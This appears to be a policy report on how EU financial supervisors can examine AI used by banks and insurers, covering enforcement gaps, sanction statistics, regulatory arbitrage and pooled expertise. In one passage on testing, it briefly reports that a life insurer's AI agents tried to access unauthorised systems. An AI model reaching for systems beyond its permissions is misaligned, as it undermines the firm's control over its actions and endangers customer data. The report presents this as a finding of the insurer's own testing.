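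### Can supervisors leave the testing to others?

One could reasonably reply that national financial supervisors do not need to test frontier models, because the AI Office and independent evaluators can do it for them. If each of the 27 member states assigned two people to the work, they would use 54 scarce specialists, and developers would face 27 sets of questions about the same model. Few financial supervisors could test the models as well as METR or the UK institute. Supervisors also already rely on outside auditors to check banks' accounts, so they are used to working from other people's findings.

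For catastrophic risks and cyber capabilities, the reply is persuasive provided that evaluators have access to the models and their findings reach supervisors, but neither is assured. ENISA waited about five months after Mythos appeared before it could test a Mythos model properly, and even then it did not have the latest one. The AI Office is required to answer national authorities only in certain high-risk cases, and evaluators' public reports may be redacted. The AI Office could improve this with little effort by giving every financial supervisor a short confidential summary of what it and outside evaluators have found about the models that banks use most.

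The reply is weaker for banks' use of the models. Evaluators test a developer's model, but a bank uses a system it has built around the model, with its own instructions, customer records and sometimes tools that let the model take actions. The life insurer whose agents tried to access unauthorised systems found the problem by testing its own agents. It could not have learned from METR's opinion of a model's alignment which of its systems the agents could open.

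National supervisors can do much of this testing themselves. Suppose the €8 billion bank uses a rented model to summarise payslips and bank statements for its loan officers. An examiner picks 300 files at random and compares each summary with the documents. If all 300 are correct, the examiner can be about 95% confident that the error rate on files like these is below 1%. At ten minutes a file, this takes 50 hours, and it requires no access to the model's inner workings. The bank would have to provide the files and the summaries that loan officers saw. If the developer updated the model halfway through the period, the examiner would need 300 files from after the update.

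## Enforcement and regulatory arbitrage

Finding a fault in a bank's AI system does borrowers little good unless an authority can order the bank to fix it. The AI Act left national governments to choose the authorities and set the rules on penalties by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most governments were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their choices. The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against a government that fails to designate an authority.

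### Which authorities can act

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, tracks which countries have designated the market surveillance authority and the notifying authority that the EU AI Act requires. A notifying authority approves outside testing bodies.

| Status on 17 June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
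| Partly settled (12) | Czechia, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Germany's implementing law of July 2026 should bring the first group to at least ten. Five of the nine small member states discussed earlier had designated both authorities by June, compared with four of the other 18. A government can designate an authority by decree in a few weeks, but staffing it takes much longer.

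National penalty rules seem to be further behind. Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, found in April that only three of the 19 countries it covered (Denmark, Finland and Italy) had a national AI law, which is where penalty rules usually appear. Nine more had proposals. Ireland had designated 15 bodies, but its AI bill was still before parliament. The Act itself caps fines for most breaches of the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

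If a country hasn't designated a market surveillance authority, this matters less in finance than in other sectors, because Article 74 of the EU AI Act makes the financial supervisor responsible by default. Estonia's Finantsinspektsioon could cite the Act if a lender questioned its role. Without national rules on penalties, though, it would probably struggle to fine the lender.

Cabas Arráiz classed 20 of 30 European countries as distributing enforcement among existing authorities, eight as concentrating it in one body, and two as undecided. Excluding Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are not in the EU, the split is 18 to eight, with Bulgaria undecided.

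These labels are not very reliable. Cabas Arráiz classed the Netherlands as centralised, but a Dutch draft law of April 2026 would divide the work among ten authorities, including the central bank and the markets authority. The Future of Life Institute calls Cyprus centralised, but Cabas Arráiz does not. The institute's entries for Cyprus, Hungary and Lithuania each name a market surveillance authority outside finance, but so does its entry for Germany, where BaFin will supervise financial firms. Neither source shows who would examine a Cypriot bank's scoring model.

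### What supervisors have done about AI so far

Most of what supervisors have published about their work on AI concerns the surveys, workshops and governance inspections described earlier. None of those accounts mentions a fine or an order to correct a particular AI model.

The closest example of a fine comes from securities law. ESMA's *Sanctions and measures imposed in Member States in 2024* (2025) lists a €12.975 million fine in Germany, the largest that year, for breaking the rules on algorithmic trading controls. The case may not have involved AI, since much trading software follows fixed rules, but it shows that authorities can punish poor control of automated systems under older laws. Estonia's 2025 order to a consumer lender is similar, because the duty to check whether borrowers can afford a loan applies with or without AI.

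Weak capacity is one of several possible reasons for the lack of AI fines. The most obvious of the others is that the EU AI Act's credit-scoring rules don't start until December 2027, so no authority can yet fine a lender for breaking them. Until then, authorities can enforce little against a bank under the Act beyond the bans in force since February 2025 and, since August 2026, duties such as telling customers that a chatbot is a machine.

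Authorities also usually take several years to impose their first sanctions under a new law, according to ESMA. They imposed none in 2024 under the EU's crypto-asset law, which had only just begun to apply. The first measure under the EU's crowdfunding regulation, adopted in October 2020, came in 2024. If the AI Act's high-risk rules follow a similar path, the first fines over credit scoring might come around 2030.

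Supervisors also settle many problems privately. An inspector who finds a badly validated model can write to the bank's management, set a deadline and check the result without any public record. There may also have been few models to find fault with, since only about 15 significant banks appeared to have AI credit scoring in production in 2025. The lack of fines is therefore weak evidence for or against supervisors' technical capacity.

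### How enforcement already varies

ESMA's figures on securities enforcement may indicate what will happen once the AI rules apply, because the same kind of authority enforces securities law. In 2024, authorities in the European Economic Area (EEA) imposed 975 sanctions and other formal measures, almost the same number as in 2023. These included 615 fines totalling €100.2 million, up from €71.3 million.

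| Country | Record in 2024 | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| France | €29.4 million in fines, the highest total | 17 fines for market manipulation made up €19.1 million |
| Germany | €16.0 million in fines | One settled case made up about 80% |
| Hungary | 182 measures, the highest number | 75 were orders to stop a practice and 63 were fines |
| Greece | 93 measures | 73 were fines |
| Italy | 84 measures | 44 were fines and 24 were temporary bans |
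| Netherlands | No measures under the EU law on alternative investment fund managers | The Dutch market for these funds is fairly large |

Hungary imposed almost a fifth of all the measures, but it clearly does not have a fifth of Europe's supervisory capacity. Part of the difference between countries is legal. Some countries require the authority to impose a sanction when it finds a breach, and some require a separate sanction for each breach. Only about half of the countries allow settlements. ESMA also counts a fine and a ban in the same case as two measures.

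ESMA's count of sanctions can also miss cases brought under national law, which can make a supervisor look neglectful. Ireland has the fourth-largest market for alternative investment funds in the EEA, but it first imposed sanctions under the EU law on their managers in 2024. ESMA's count leaves out a €10.78 million fine that the Central Bank of Ireland imposed on a firm in 2022 under its own rulebook for such funds.

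The total fines a single authority imposes also vary widely from one period to the next. Portugal's markets supervisor, the CMVM, imposed ten fines worth €148,750 in all of 2025 (Executive Digest, *CMVM aplicou 10 coimas no valor total de 148 mil euros*, 2026), then €347,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Alves, *CMVM aplicou 347 mil euros em coimas no terceiro trimestre*, 2026). The CMVM is very unlikely to have become several times more capable in between. Malta's penalties fell from €926,485 in 2024 (MFSA, 2025) to €570,673 in 2025 (The Malta Independent, *MFSA imposed €570,673 in penalties in 2025*, 2026).

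Even an accurate count of sanctions is hard to interpret, because a supervisor that firms fear may have few breaches to punish. The MFSA's *ESMA Publishes Consolidated Report on Sanctions and Measures Imposed in 2024* presents the authority's nine settlements, the same number as France, as evidence of efficient enforcement. They could equally be a sign of reluctance to fight cases to the end. ESMA warned against judging supervisors by the number or size of their sanctions, but it also found that authorities use their powers unequally and that market size does not always explain the difference.

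A count of AI fines would probably be an even more misleading measure of technical capacity. In 2024, authorities imposed 209 measures under the law on alternative fund managers, 50 of them for failing to report to the supervisor or to make an annual report available, which are easy breaches to prove. Under the AI Act, the easy cases will be missing registrations and incomplete files. An authority could fine 20 lenders for these without employing anyone who can test a model. Another that spent the same year proving that one lender's model treats older applicants unfairly would have shown more technical capacity.

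### When a firm gains by moving

Weak enforcement in one EU country matters to the others because passporting lets a firm serve the whole EU from a single country. Firms can choose the country with the lightest rules or the weakest checks, which is regulatory arbitrage. The AI Act sets the same rules across the EU, so firms would mainly be comparing how strictly each country enforces them.

Consider a firm that falls short of the rules and would do so wherever it was based. It gains by moving from country 1 to country 2 if

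(p1 − p2)F + (C1 − C2) > M

where p is the yearly chance that the supervisor catches it, F is the fine, C is the yearly cost of compliance, and M is the cost of moving, spread over the years the firm expects to stay. Suppose the chance is 20% in country 1 and 5% in country 2, the fine is €5 million, compliance is €0.4 million a year cheaper in country 2, and moving costs €0.8 million a year. The lower risk is worth €0.75 million, so the gain is €1.15 million and the firm moves. If country 2 raises its chance of catching the firm to 15%, the gain falls to €0.65 million and the firm stays. The break-even point is 12%.

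A firm's chance of being caught depends on how often the supervisor examines it and whether the examiners recognise the fault. A supervisor that examines every firm once in four years and recognises the fault in 80% of examinations catches 20% of firms with the fault each year. One that examines just as often but has no statistician might recognise the fault in 20% of examinations and so catch 5% a year, though both would report the same number of inspections. If the weaker supervisor hired people who could recognise the fault 60% of the time, it would catch 15% a year without any extra inspections, which would remove the firm's reason to move to its jurisdiction.

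Higher fines do not solve the problem, and they can make it worse. If the fine rises equally in both countries, any difference in the chance of being caught is worth more to the firm. With the same 20% chance in country 1 and the same saving on compliance, the firm moves in these cases:

| Fine | Moving costs €0.8 million a year | Moving costs €1.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | Never | Never |
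| €5 million | If country 2's chance is below 12% | Never |
| €10 million | If it is below 16% | If it is below 9% |
| €15 million | If it is below about 17% | If it is below about 13% |

A higher fine also gives the firm a stronger reason to comply and stay where it is, an effect the table leaves out. The model omits other factors, such as tax, language, the supply of skilled staff, and the cost of an order to stop using a system, which could exceed any fine. A firm that complies fully expects no fine, so it would compare only compliance costs.

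The model also assumes that the firm knows its chances. At present it would have to guess, because no supervisor publishes how many of its staff can test an AI model. Publishing these figures would help both governments and firms find the gaps. It is probably still worthwhile, since law firms and consultants who deal with supervisors every week already have a fair idea of which ones ask hard questions.

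Firms differ most in what it would cost them to move to another country. An established bank with branches, staff and deposits in one country would find moving very expensive. A foreign company choosing its first EU base pays nothing extra for choosing one country over another, so even a small difference in supervision can affect its decision. Regulatory arbitrage is therefore easiest to look for among new entrants.

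### Malta's crypto licence

Crypto companies are a good test of regulatory arbitrage because under MiCA, the EU's law on markets in crypto-assets, a licence from one national supervisor is valid across the EEA. Malta's MFSA granted its first licences to service providers on 27 January 2025, a few weeks after the rules began to apply. By July it had granted five of the 39 licences issued, behind Germany's 12 and the Netherlands' 11, according to CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*. Malta therefore accounted for 13% of the licences, with about 0.1% of the EEA's population. In June, Reuters had reported that a senior regulatory official doubted whether such a small authority could approve so many applications so quickly and still check them properly.

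ESMA's board had already decided in April to review how the MFSA authorised and supervised one unnamed provider. One aim was to prevent regulatory arbitrage, according to Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations ESMA recommendations in peer review report*.

The review found that the MFSA fully met expectations on resources, with good crypto expertise and enough supervisors, contrary to the doubts about its staffing. It listed the recruitment of crypto specialists among the good practices. The MFSA has grown from 230 staff in 2018 to 550, and opened its own academy because qualified people were hard to find, as its chief officer for supervision, Christopher Buttigieg, told BusinessNow.mt.

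The review found that the MFSA only partially met expectations in licensing the company. When it approved the company, the MFSA had not resolved material issues in the business plan, possible conflicts of interest, governance, ICT risks and controls against money laundering. ESMA's reviewers thought that the process "should have been more thorough" and should have taken longer. They judged that later supervision largely met expectations.

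A shortage of staff therefore does not explain this licence, because the MFSA had enough people but granted the licence before they had finished their work. Its incentives may be part of the explanation, since an authority that hopes to attract firms has a reason to grant licences quickly, however good its specialists are. Buttigieg recalled that the government decided in 2017 that it wanted crypto as another pillar of the economy, and he said carrying out the review's recommendations would make Malta stronger "both in attracting companies" and in supervising them. The MFSA's chief executive hoped the review would give confidence to firms considering a Maltese licence.

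Some evidence suggests that light supervision was not Malta's main attraction. More than 180 crypto companies were registered there when Malta began licensing them under its own earlier law, and only 13 ended up with a licence. Its supervisor also had several years of experience with the industry, which gave companies a reason besides speed to choose Malta. Germany had granted more than twice as many licences as Malta, which would be odd if companies were mainly seeking light supervision. The review established that one authorisation was too hasty, but not that the company had chosen Malta for that reason.

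Other supervisors reacted sharply. In September 2025 the markets supervisors of France, Italy and Austria jointly called for stronger European rules, including direct supervision of the largest crypto firms by ESMA, and the French authority, the AMF, did not rule out challenging licences granted elsewhere. *EU countries agree to shift major financial market oversight to ESMA* (Euronews, 2026) reported that member states agreed in October 2026 to give ESMA more powers over financial markets. Before the joint call, Buttigieg had said of past criticism from regulators such as the AMF that talking directly to the other authority often resolves concerns. He also called the trust between supervisors delicate, which seems right. If the AMF stopped trusting Maltese licences, its own specialists would have to spend time on firms that another authority had already checked.

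ESMA addressed its conclusions to every national supervisor, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025). But a peer review ends in recommendations and does not replace the supervisor's decision. The MFSA gave itself until the end of September 2025 to carry out the recommendations.

### Data protection in Ireland

Ireland's record on data protection provides a longer test, under stronger European oversight. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it. Meta, Google, TikTok and other large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission leads cases that affect people in every member state. Campaigners and other authorities complained for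 years that it was too slow and too lenient.

Two decisions support the complaint about leniency. The commission proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for failing to tell users clearly how it handled their data. Other national authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board (on which they all sit) issued a binding decision, and in 2021 the commission fined WhatsApp €225 million. The commission also proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States. The board required one, and in 2023 the commission fined Meta €1.2 billion.

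This is still weak evidence of arbitrage. Most of these companies had settled in Ireland before the GDPR applied, for reasons that included low corporate tax, the English language and a good supply of skilled staff. It is better evidence that a company can benefit from lenient enforcement without relocating to get it. The Irish case also shows that total fines are a poor measure of strictness. Ireland now has the highest total of GDPR fines in the EU, partly because other countries' authorities pushed its fines up.

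### Who is responsible for a passported firm

Suppose an insurer licensed in Luxembourg sells life insurance to people in Belgium and uses AI to set their premiums. Article 74 of the EU AI Act makes the insurer's financial supervisor responsible for checking the system, which suggests the Luxembourg authority. But under the EU's general market surveillance rules, each authority is responsible for products in its own territory, and the people the system might treat unfairly live in Belgium. The Act does not expressly say which authority is responsible when an insurer sells across borders under its home licence. The more natural reading is that the Luxembourg authority is, especially if the insurer has no branch in Belgium.

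Under that reading, Belgian customers depend on how well Luxembourg's insurance supervisor can test a pricing model. The Belgian authority can still act against a system it finds in breach of the Act. If the breach has effects beyond Belgium, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. They can object to its measures, and the Commission then settles the dispute. But the Belgian authority first has to find the breach, and the insurer's records and developers are in another country. The AI Act has no equivalent of the data protection board's power to tell the lead authority what fine to impose.

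Which supervisor is responsible is less clear for a branch, because host supervisors already check some of its dealings with customers. It would help if home and host authorities agreed before December 2027 which of them examines the AI systems of firms with many customers abroad. Otherwise both may examine the same system, or each may assume that the other has done so.

### Where AI in finance differs

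Banks are less able than crypto companies to shop around for an easy licence. In the banking union the ECB grants every bank's licence, even a small bank's, so a hasty national supervisor cannot approve a bank alone. Moving is also expensive for a lender because its scoring model depends on local repayment records and credit registers, and a model trained on German borrowers might work badly on Portuguese ones. Non-bank consumer lenders generally have no EU-wide passport, so Estonia's 41 creditors could not simply use an Estonian licence to lend in Finland.

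Insurers and payment firms are more exposed because they passport widely and no counterpart to the ECB supervises them. The AI Act classes life and health insurance pricing as high-risk, and an insurer that sells mainly online can choose its home country fairly freely. Moving would cost such firms as little as the lowest-cost column in the table above, or less.

A large group could move its model more cheaply than its bank. It could place the company that develops its scoring model in a country where it expects few questions, and have its banks elsewhere use the model. Under the AI Act, that company would be the provider and have heavier duties than the banks, which would be deployers. Most Luxembourg firms that use AI already rely on data scientists at group level, so the arrangement would look ordinary. Each bank's supervisor could still examine how the bank uses the model, but the provider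 would hold the testing records. An outside software house has even more freedom because it needs no financial licence.

ESMA's sanctions report, the accounts of the Malta review, and the maps of national AI authorities contain no case of arbitrage over AI supervision. The credit-scoring and insurance rules do not apply until December 2027, so any firm that had already moved would have done so in anticipation of them. The Malta and Ireland cases make the risk plausible, but neither shows that a firm chose its country for weak supervision.

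Supervisors will be able to look for early signs of regulatory arbitrage in the EU database of high-risk systems, which will include each provider's name and address. If a country with few lenders turns out to be home to many providers of credit-scoring systems, other supervisors should ask why. The reason may be innocent, such as a strong local software industry. The quickest way to check would be to test one of those systems on applicants in another country and compare the results with the provider's own assessment.

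## Pooling expertise across the EU

If each of the nine small member states discussed earlier hired a minimum team of five, they would employ 45 AI specialists. Luxembourg's known caseload came to about 1.2 posts and Estonia's, on a mid-range assumption, to about 1.8. Nine countries with similar caseloads would need only 11 to 16 specialists, leaving about 30 without enough AI work. EU bodies offer national supervisors several ways to share expertise instead, from a free course in Florence to transferring supervision of some firms to ESMA.

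### Training

The European Commission opened the EU Supervisory Digital Finance Academy in October 2022 with money from the Technical Support Instrument, an EU fund that helps governments carry out reforms (European Commission, *Commission launches first Academy for digital finance supervisory authorities*, 2022). The Florence School of Banking and Finance runs it with the three European Supervisory Authorities. The academy started with 26 authorities from 20 member states. By 2026 it had 44 authorities from all 27 member states (Florence School of Banking and Finance, 2026).

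The courses cost the authorities little beyond staff time. According to EU-SDFA's *FAQ*, each authority has a fixed number of free seats in every training week, and the school reimburses travel and accommodation. The Florence School of Banking and Finance reported that 34 people from 28 authorities attended one week in 2023, or roughly one person each. This arrangement suits small supervisors, because an authority with 150 staff gets about as much help as one with 3,000.

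The academy ran its course on supervising AI in March and May 2026. EU-SDFA's *Advanced courses for the Academic Cycle 2025-2026* (2025) describes a four-day programme that matches the steps of a real examination fairly well. Participants learn how machine learning and language models work, then study explanation techniques, fairness metrics, model drift and the documents that the AI Act requires. They also practise auditing a system. They need a basic understanding of machine learning but not programming skills. Someone who has taken the course should be able to see that the small lender's clean test for age bias proves little, but might still be unable to rerun the lender's model.

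A separate four-day hackathon in May was for people who write code or help develop supervisory tools. Teams from different authorities built prototypes. The suggested projects included a chatbot, a tool for supervising anti-money-laundering controls, and a synthetic data generator. None was a tool for testing a firm's model, although synthetic data could be a starting point for one.

There is little evidence that the courses change supervision. EU-SDFA's *Creating a common European culture of digital finance supervision* reports more than 2,000 supervisors trained and more than 56 activities. That is about 36 people per activity, close to the 34 who attended the 2023 week, so the academy may be counting people once for each activity they attended, in which case the number of individuals trained would be lower. Participants receive a certificate for attending and can earn a second by passing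 a test, but neither shows whether they later examined firms differently. The academy could test this cheaply by sending past participants a bank's validation report with a planted flaw and comparing their answers with those of colleagues still waiting for a place.

The academy is also temporary. The Commission planned it for three years and has extended it to 2028, so without another extension the courses will end within about a year of the start of the credit-scoring rules. Banking supervisors, unlike those who work only on insurance or securities, can also train through the ECB's programme with the same school, described in Florence School of Banking and Finance's *SSM Partnership*. That programme was meant to train about 6,000 people over at least four years, and the school now expects about 7,000 over at least six. It covers new skills such as dealing with cyber risk and aims to make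 supervision more consistent between countries.

### Borrowed experts and laboratories

The AI Act's scientific panel can lend specialists to authorities that have none. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts for two-year terms, with backgrounds that include engineering and technical auditing (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Each member state must have at least one expert on the panel, and no country may have more than three (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The panel's main job is to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models and alert it to models that could pose a risk to the whole EU.

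Under the Commission's implementing regulation on the panel, national market surveillance authorities should also be able to call on it for help when they enforce the AI Act. Member states may have to pay for this under Article 69 of the Act. The Commission sets the fees, and must consider both cost-effectiveness and the need for every member state to have effective access to the experts.

A full examination by an expert from the panel would cost €120,000, assuming a fee of €1,000 a day and the 960 hours (120 working days) used earlier. That is more than the German government allows for a BaFin post for a year and about four-fifths of Finantsinspektsioon's training budget. At the same rate, ten days of a statistician's time to check one bias test would cost €10,000. The panel could therefore be good value for a narrow question, but a small supervisor that relied on it for full examinations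 might do just as well to hire someone.

The panel's experts may also know little about lending. The regulation requires them to be independent of any provider of AI systems, and a bank that builds its own scoring model is a provider. Many of the people who know credit scoring best work for such banks or for software vendors, so the rule protects against conflicts of interest but probably excludes a good deal of expertise. The panel is in place, but no financial supervisor has yet needed its help to enforce the credit-scoring rules, which don't start until December 2027.

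Experts also need facilities to test AI models. Article 84 of the Act tells the Commission to designate EU testing support structures, which would test AI systems at the request of market surveillance authorities and give them technical advice. EU product law allows the EU budget to pay for these structures. The June 2026 appointments covered the panel and an advisory forum of outside interests, but no testing structure. The Act sets no deadline for designating one, so a supervisor planning its first examinations for early 2028 should not count on having one by then.

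A shared laboratory would suit this work well, because a permanent team would get faster at preparing the software and data with each bank. It could also run the tests that equality bodies request from small authorities. But the national supervisor would first have to obtain the fitted model and the applicants' records, and send them to the laboratory in a way that data-protection law allows. The laboratory would also depend on the examiner to request the right files from the bank.

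### Joint teams

The ECB's joint supervisory teams, one for each of the roughly 110 significant banks, are the EU's longest-running way of pooling supervisors. The banks' fees cover the ECB's share of the cost, and the national authorities pay their own staff. The review of banks' capital models, which involved 200 investigations and found more than 5,000 shortcomings, is good evidence that mixed European teams can do demanding technical work. A small national authority could not have carried out that many investigations, and its staff would have seen too few models to know which faults were common.

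But these teams work only on the soundness of large banks. An Estonian modeller who has spent three years on a joint team may be excellent at checking AI credit scoring, but she can't examine one of the country's 41 creditors until Finantsinspektsioon takes her off that team or she has time.

DORA's joint examination teams pool supervisors to oversee critical technology suppliers. They work under a single directorate of the three European Supervisory Authorities, according to EBA's *DORA oversight*. Banco de España, which has contributed two full-time supervisors, says more than 50 authorities from 27 countries take part. If 50 authorities each contributed two supervisors, there would be about 100 for the 19 critical suppliers, or about five each. The rules for forming the teams, which Springlex (2025) reproduces, require the lead overseer to consider suppliers' technology, where they operate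 and how financial firms use them.

DORA makes the suppliers pay fees that cover the overseers' costs, including the joint teams. A small supervisor can therefore recover its costs, but it still has to do without the person it lent. Losing two people would be minor for Banco de España, but at Finantsinspektsioon they could be a large part of the staff who understand cloud security. The teams also take time to build. Banco de España described 2025, the first year of DORA, as a year of progress on methods, procedures and governance.

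No such team exists for AI credit scoring, although the case for one is quite strong where many lenders use the same vendor. Suppose five lenders in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania rent the same scoring software, and each is as small as the lender in the earlier example. By pooling the lenders' records, examiners could test for a five-point gap for older applicants after one year instead of four. A national supervisor could do this alone only if all five lenders were in its country.

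The authorities could start with Article 74 of the AI Act, which lets them propose joint investigations into a category of high-risk systems that presents a serious risk in two or more member states. The AI Office must support the coordination. But someone must first find signs of a serious risk, which may be possible only by pooling the records. The three Baltic supervisors could still agree on the same questions and data format, then combine their results without exchanging individual applicants' records.

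### Common answers to common questions

Small supervisors lack answers to many questions that the other 26 EU countries also face. The AI Board has a subgroup on financial services, and the EBA takes part in it. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* lists the EBA's plans for 2026 and 2027, which are to promote a common approach and cooperation between financial supervisors and market surveillance authorities, and to advise the AI Office where needed. Taking part requires staff time, which is hardest to spare at authorities that may have only one AI specialist.

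So far, the work has produced little that an examiner could use. At its June 2026 meeting, the AI Board reviewed countries' progress in setting up their authorities and endorsed more documents from one of its subgroups, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act* notes that the EBA plans no new guidelines of its own.

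Written guidance can replace some expertise. If the subgroup published a table of how many applicants a bias test needs, a lawyer with no statistical training could reject the small lender's test by looking up one number. A shared set of invented applicants would let every authority compare its lenders the same way. The subgroup could also decide whether logistic regression counts as AI. That decision would change most countries' caseloads more than any amount of training, though a national court might disagree with it. Such guidance would do little to help an examiner assess a lender that follows it on paper and still has an unfair model.

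### Moving supervision to ESMA

The most drastic remedy is to move supervision of some firms from national authorities to the EU. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a market integration and supervision package under which ESMA would directly supervise certain trading platforms, central counterparties (which stand between buyers and sellers) and central securities depositories, and all crypto-asset service providers, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents a wide-ranging legislative package*. The package is meant to deepen EU capital markets, not to solve a shortage of AI specialists, but it would change which supervisors need them.

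Supporters of EU-level supervision argue that a single market needs a single supervisor for its largest firms. In a July 2026 discussion reported by Agence Europe, the Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, wanted ESMA to supervise many large cross-border firms directly and to have an independent executive board. His French counterpart, Roland Lescure, said that markets could not integrate without integrated supervision.

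ESMA would also be better placed than a national supervisor to notice when many firms' trading models react to the same signal, a risk that few authorities monitor. It could employ a full team of model specialists and have enough work for them.

Luxembourg has been the most outspoken critic. Its finance minister, Gilles Roth, called the efficiency gains "highly questionable" and said, "Costs of double-layered supervision are tremendous", according to Agence Europe's *Divided over ESMA's future role, EU countries insist on cost control*. He also pointed to legal doubts that the Council's lawyers had raised under the Meroni doctrine, which limits how much discretion EU agencies can have. When ministers first discussed the plan, one objection was that ESMA had little experience of direct supervision, according to Agence Europe's *Contrasting reactions from EU countries to plan for enhanced market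 supervision*. This objection is fair, though ESMA can only gain that experience by supervising more firms.

Eunews (2026) reported in May that eleven countries, including Italy, Czechia, Malta, Latvia and Lithuania, wanted to limit ESMA's role. National interest also plays a part. Luxembourg feared that its financial centre would suffer if the CSSF lost extensive powers, according to Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026). A supervisor close to its firms can be valuable because it knows them well, but that closeness worries other countries when they suspect the supervisor of being lenient.

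On 9 October, the Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) announced the member states' position, which is narrower than the Commission's proposal.

| Question | Commission, December 2025 | Member states, October 2026 | Parliament's economic committee, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counterparties and securities depositories | ESMA supervises major ones | ESMA supervises major ones | ESMA supervises all of them |
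| Crypto-asset service providers | ESMA supervises all of them | ESMA supervises only the most significant cross-border ones at first | Still to be negotiated with member states |

Under the member states' version, a full-time board of a chair and five independent members would make ESMA's decisions about the firms it supervises (The Brussels Times, *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, 2026). National authorities would keep control of ESMA's regulatory decisions and budget. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a newsletter from a public-affairs firm, estimated that only ten to fifteen crypto firms would move to ESMA, and noted that national authorities could pause most of the new board's decisions. Germany, like smaller countries, protected its supervisor's territory, as Deutsche Börse would stay with BaFin. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the EU commissioner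 for financial markets, warned that the deal would not reduce fragmentation as intended, according to El Español's *El Ecofin descafeína la supervisión centralizada de los mercados de capitales* (2026).

On 7 December, Parliament's economic committee adopted a more ambitious position, which Paperjam's *Le Parlement européen veut élargir les pouvoirs de l'Esma* contrasts with the compromise Roth had supported. The committee also approved a mandate to open negotiations with the member states, according to the EPP Group's *Build a real European capital market for European companies*. EU leaders had called for a final agreement by the end of 2026, but that now looks very unlikely.

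Neither version would do much to improve oversight of AI in lending or insurance. The transfer excludes banks and insurers, so national supervisors would still have to check credit scoring and life insurance pricing. Most licensed crypto firms would also stay under the supervision of the country that licensed them, at least at first. ESMA would be hiring technical staff from the same small pool as everyone else, and the best candidates might already work for national authorities.

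### The British comparison

The United Kingdom has fewer institutions to coordinate. In July 2026 the Bank of England launched the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, where systemically important banks and market infrastructure companies compare their experience of using frontier AI for cyber defence. According to the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)*, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre also take part. The forum imposes no new rules. Its description does not name the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, as a participant, so the forum is not a formal channel between the institute and bank supervisors.

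The forum is for UK-headquartered groups, so it appears to exclude the British arms of US banks, which made up most of the few banks in Britain that had access to Mythos in July. Participants may learn less without the banks that have the most experience of the model.

Britain still has one clear advantage. The Bank of England supervises small banks as well as large ones, so what its staff learn at the forum can affect how they supervise a building society. In the EU, a small bank's national supervisor will hear only second-hand what the ECB learns from the large banks' action plans. The ECB could help by sending national supervisors an anonymised summary of the weaknesses in those plans. Britain's arrangement covers only cybersecurity, however, so it would not help anyone test a credit score.

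### What a small supervisor would still need

| Option | Staff and skills | Data | Tools | Access to systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy | Better generalists, but no extra people | None | Prototypes at most | None |
| Scientific panel | Specialists for short tasks, possibly for a fee | None | Whatever the experts bring | Depends on the national authority's powers |
| EU testing facilities | Technical advice | None | Could fill most of the gap | The authority must obtain the model first |
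| ECB joint teams | Experience with large banks' models | Findings from other banks | The ECB's software | Strong at significant banks, for prudential purposes |
| DORA joint teams | Experience with technology suppliers, in exchange for lending staff | Information on critical suppliers | Shared examination methods | Strong at the 19 designated suppliers |
| AI Board subgroup and EBA | Written guidance in place of some expertise | Could make surveys comparable | Could agree on a common test set | Could settle which country examines a passported firm |
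| ESMA supervision | Full teams for the firms that move | A view across large markets | One set for those firms | Direct, for those firms |

Tools are the easiest gap to fill with outside help, because one laboratory could serve all 27 EU countries. Fairness data are harder to pool, because the records belong to individual lenders and supervisors must first request them. Access to frontier models will depend mostly on the AI Office and ENISA, whichever of these options the EU develops.

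Suppose that in 2028 Finantsinspektsioon wants to examine a consumer lender's model, and everything in the table works. It sends the lender the shared test cases and finds that the model scores older applicants lower than otherwise identical younger ones. A panel expert helps to design a larger test, and the EU laboratory runs it on the lender's past applications. Finantsinspektsioon would still need somebody to tell the expert what to look for, check whether the lender has handed over the right model, and explain the result to the lender's lawyers. One well-trained modeller could do this, with a colleague able to take over if she leaves. Finantsinspektsioon would also have to sign the order and defend it in court, which is hard if none of its staff understand the test.
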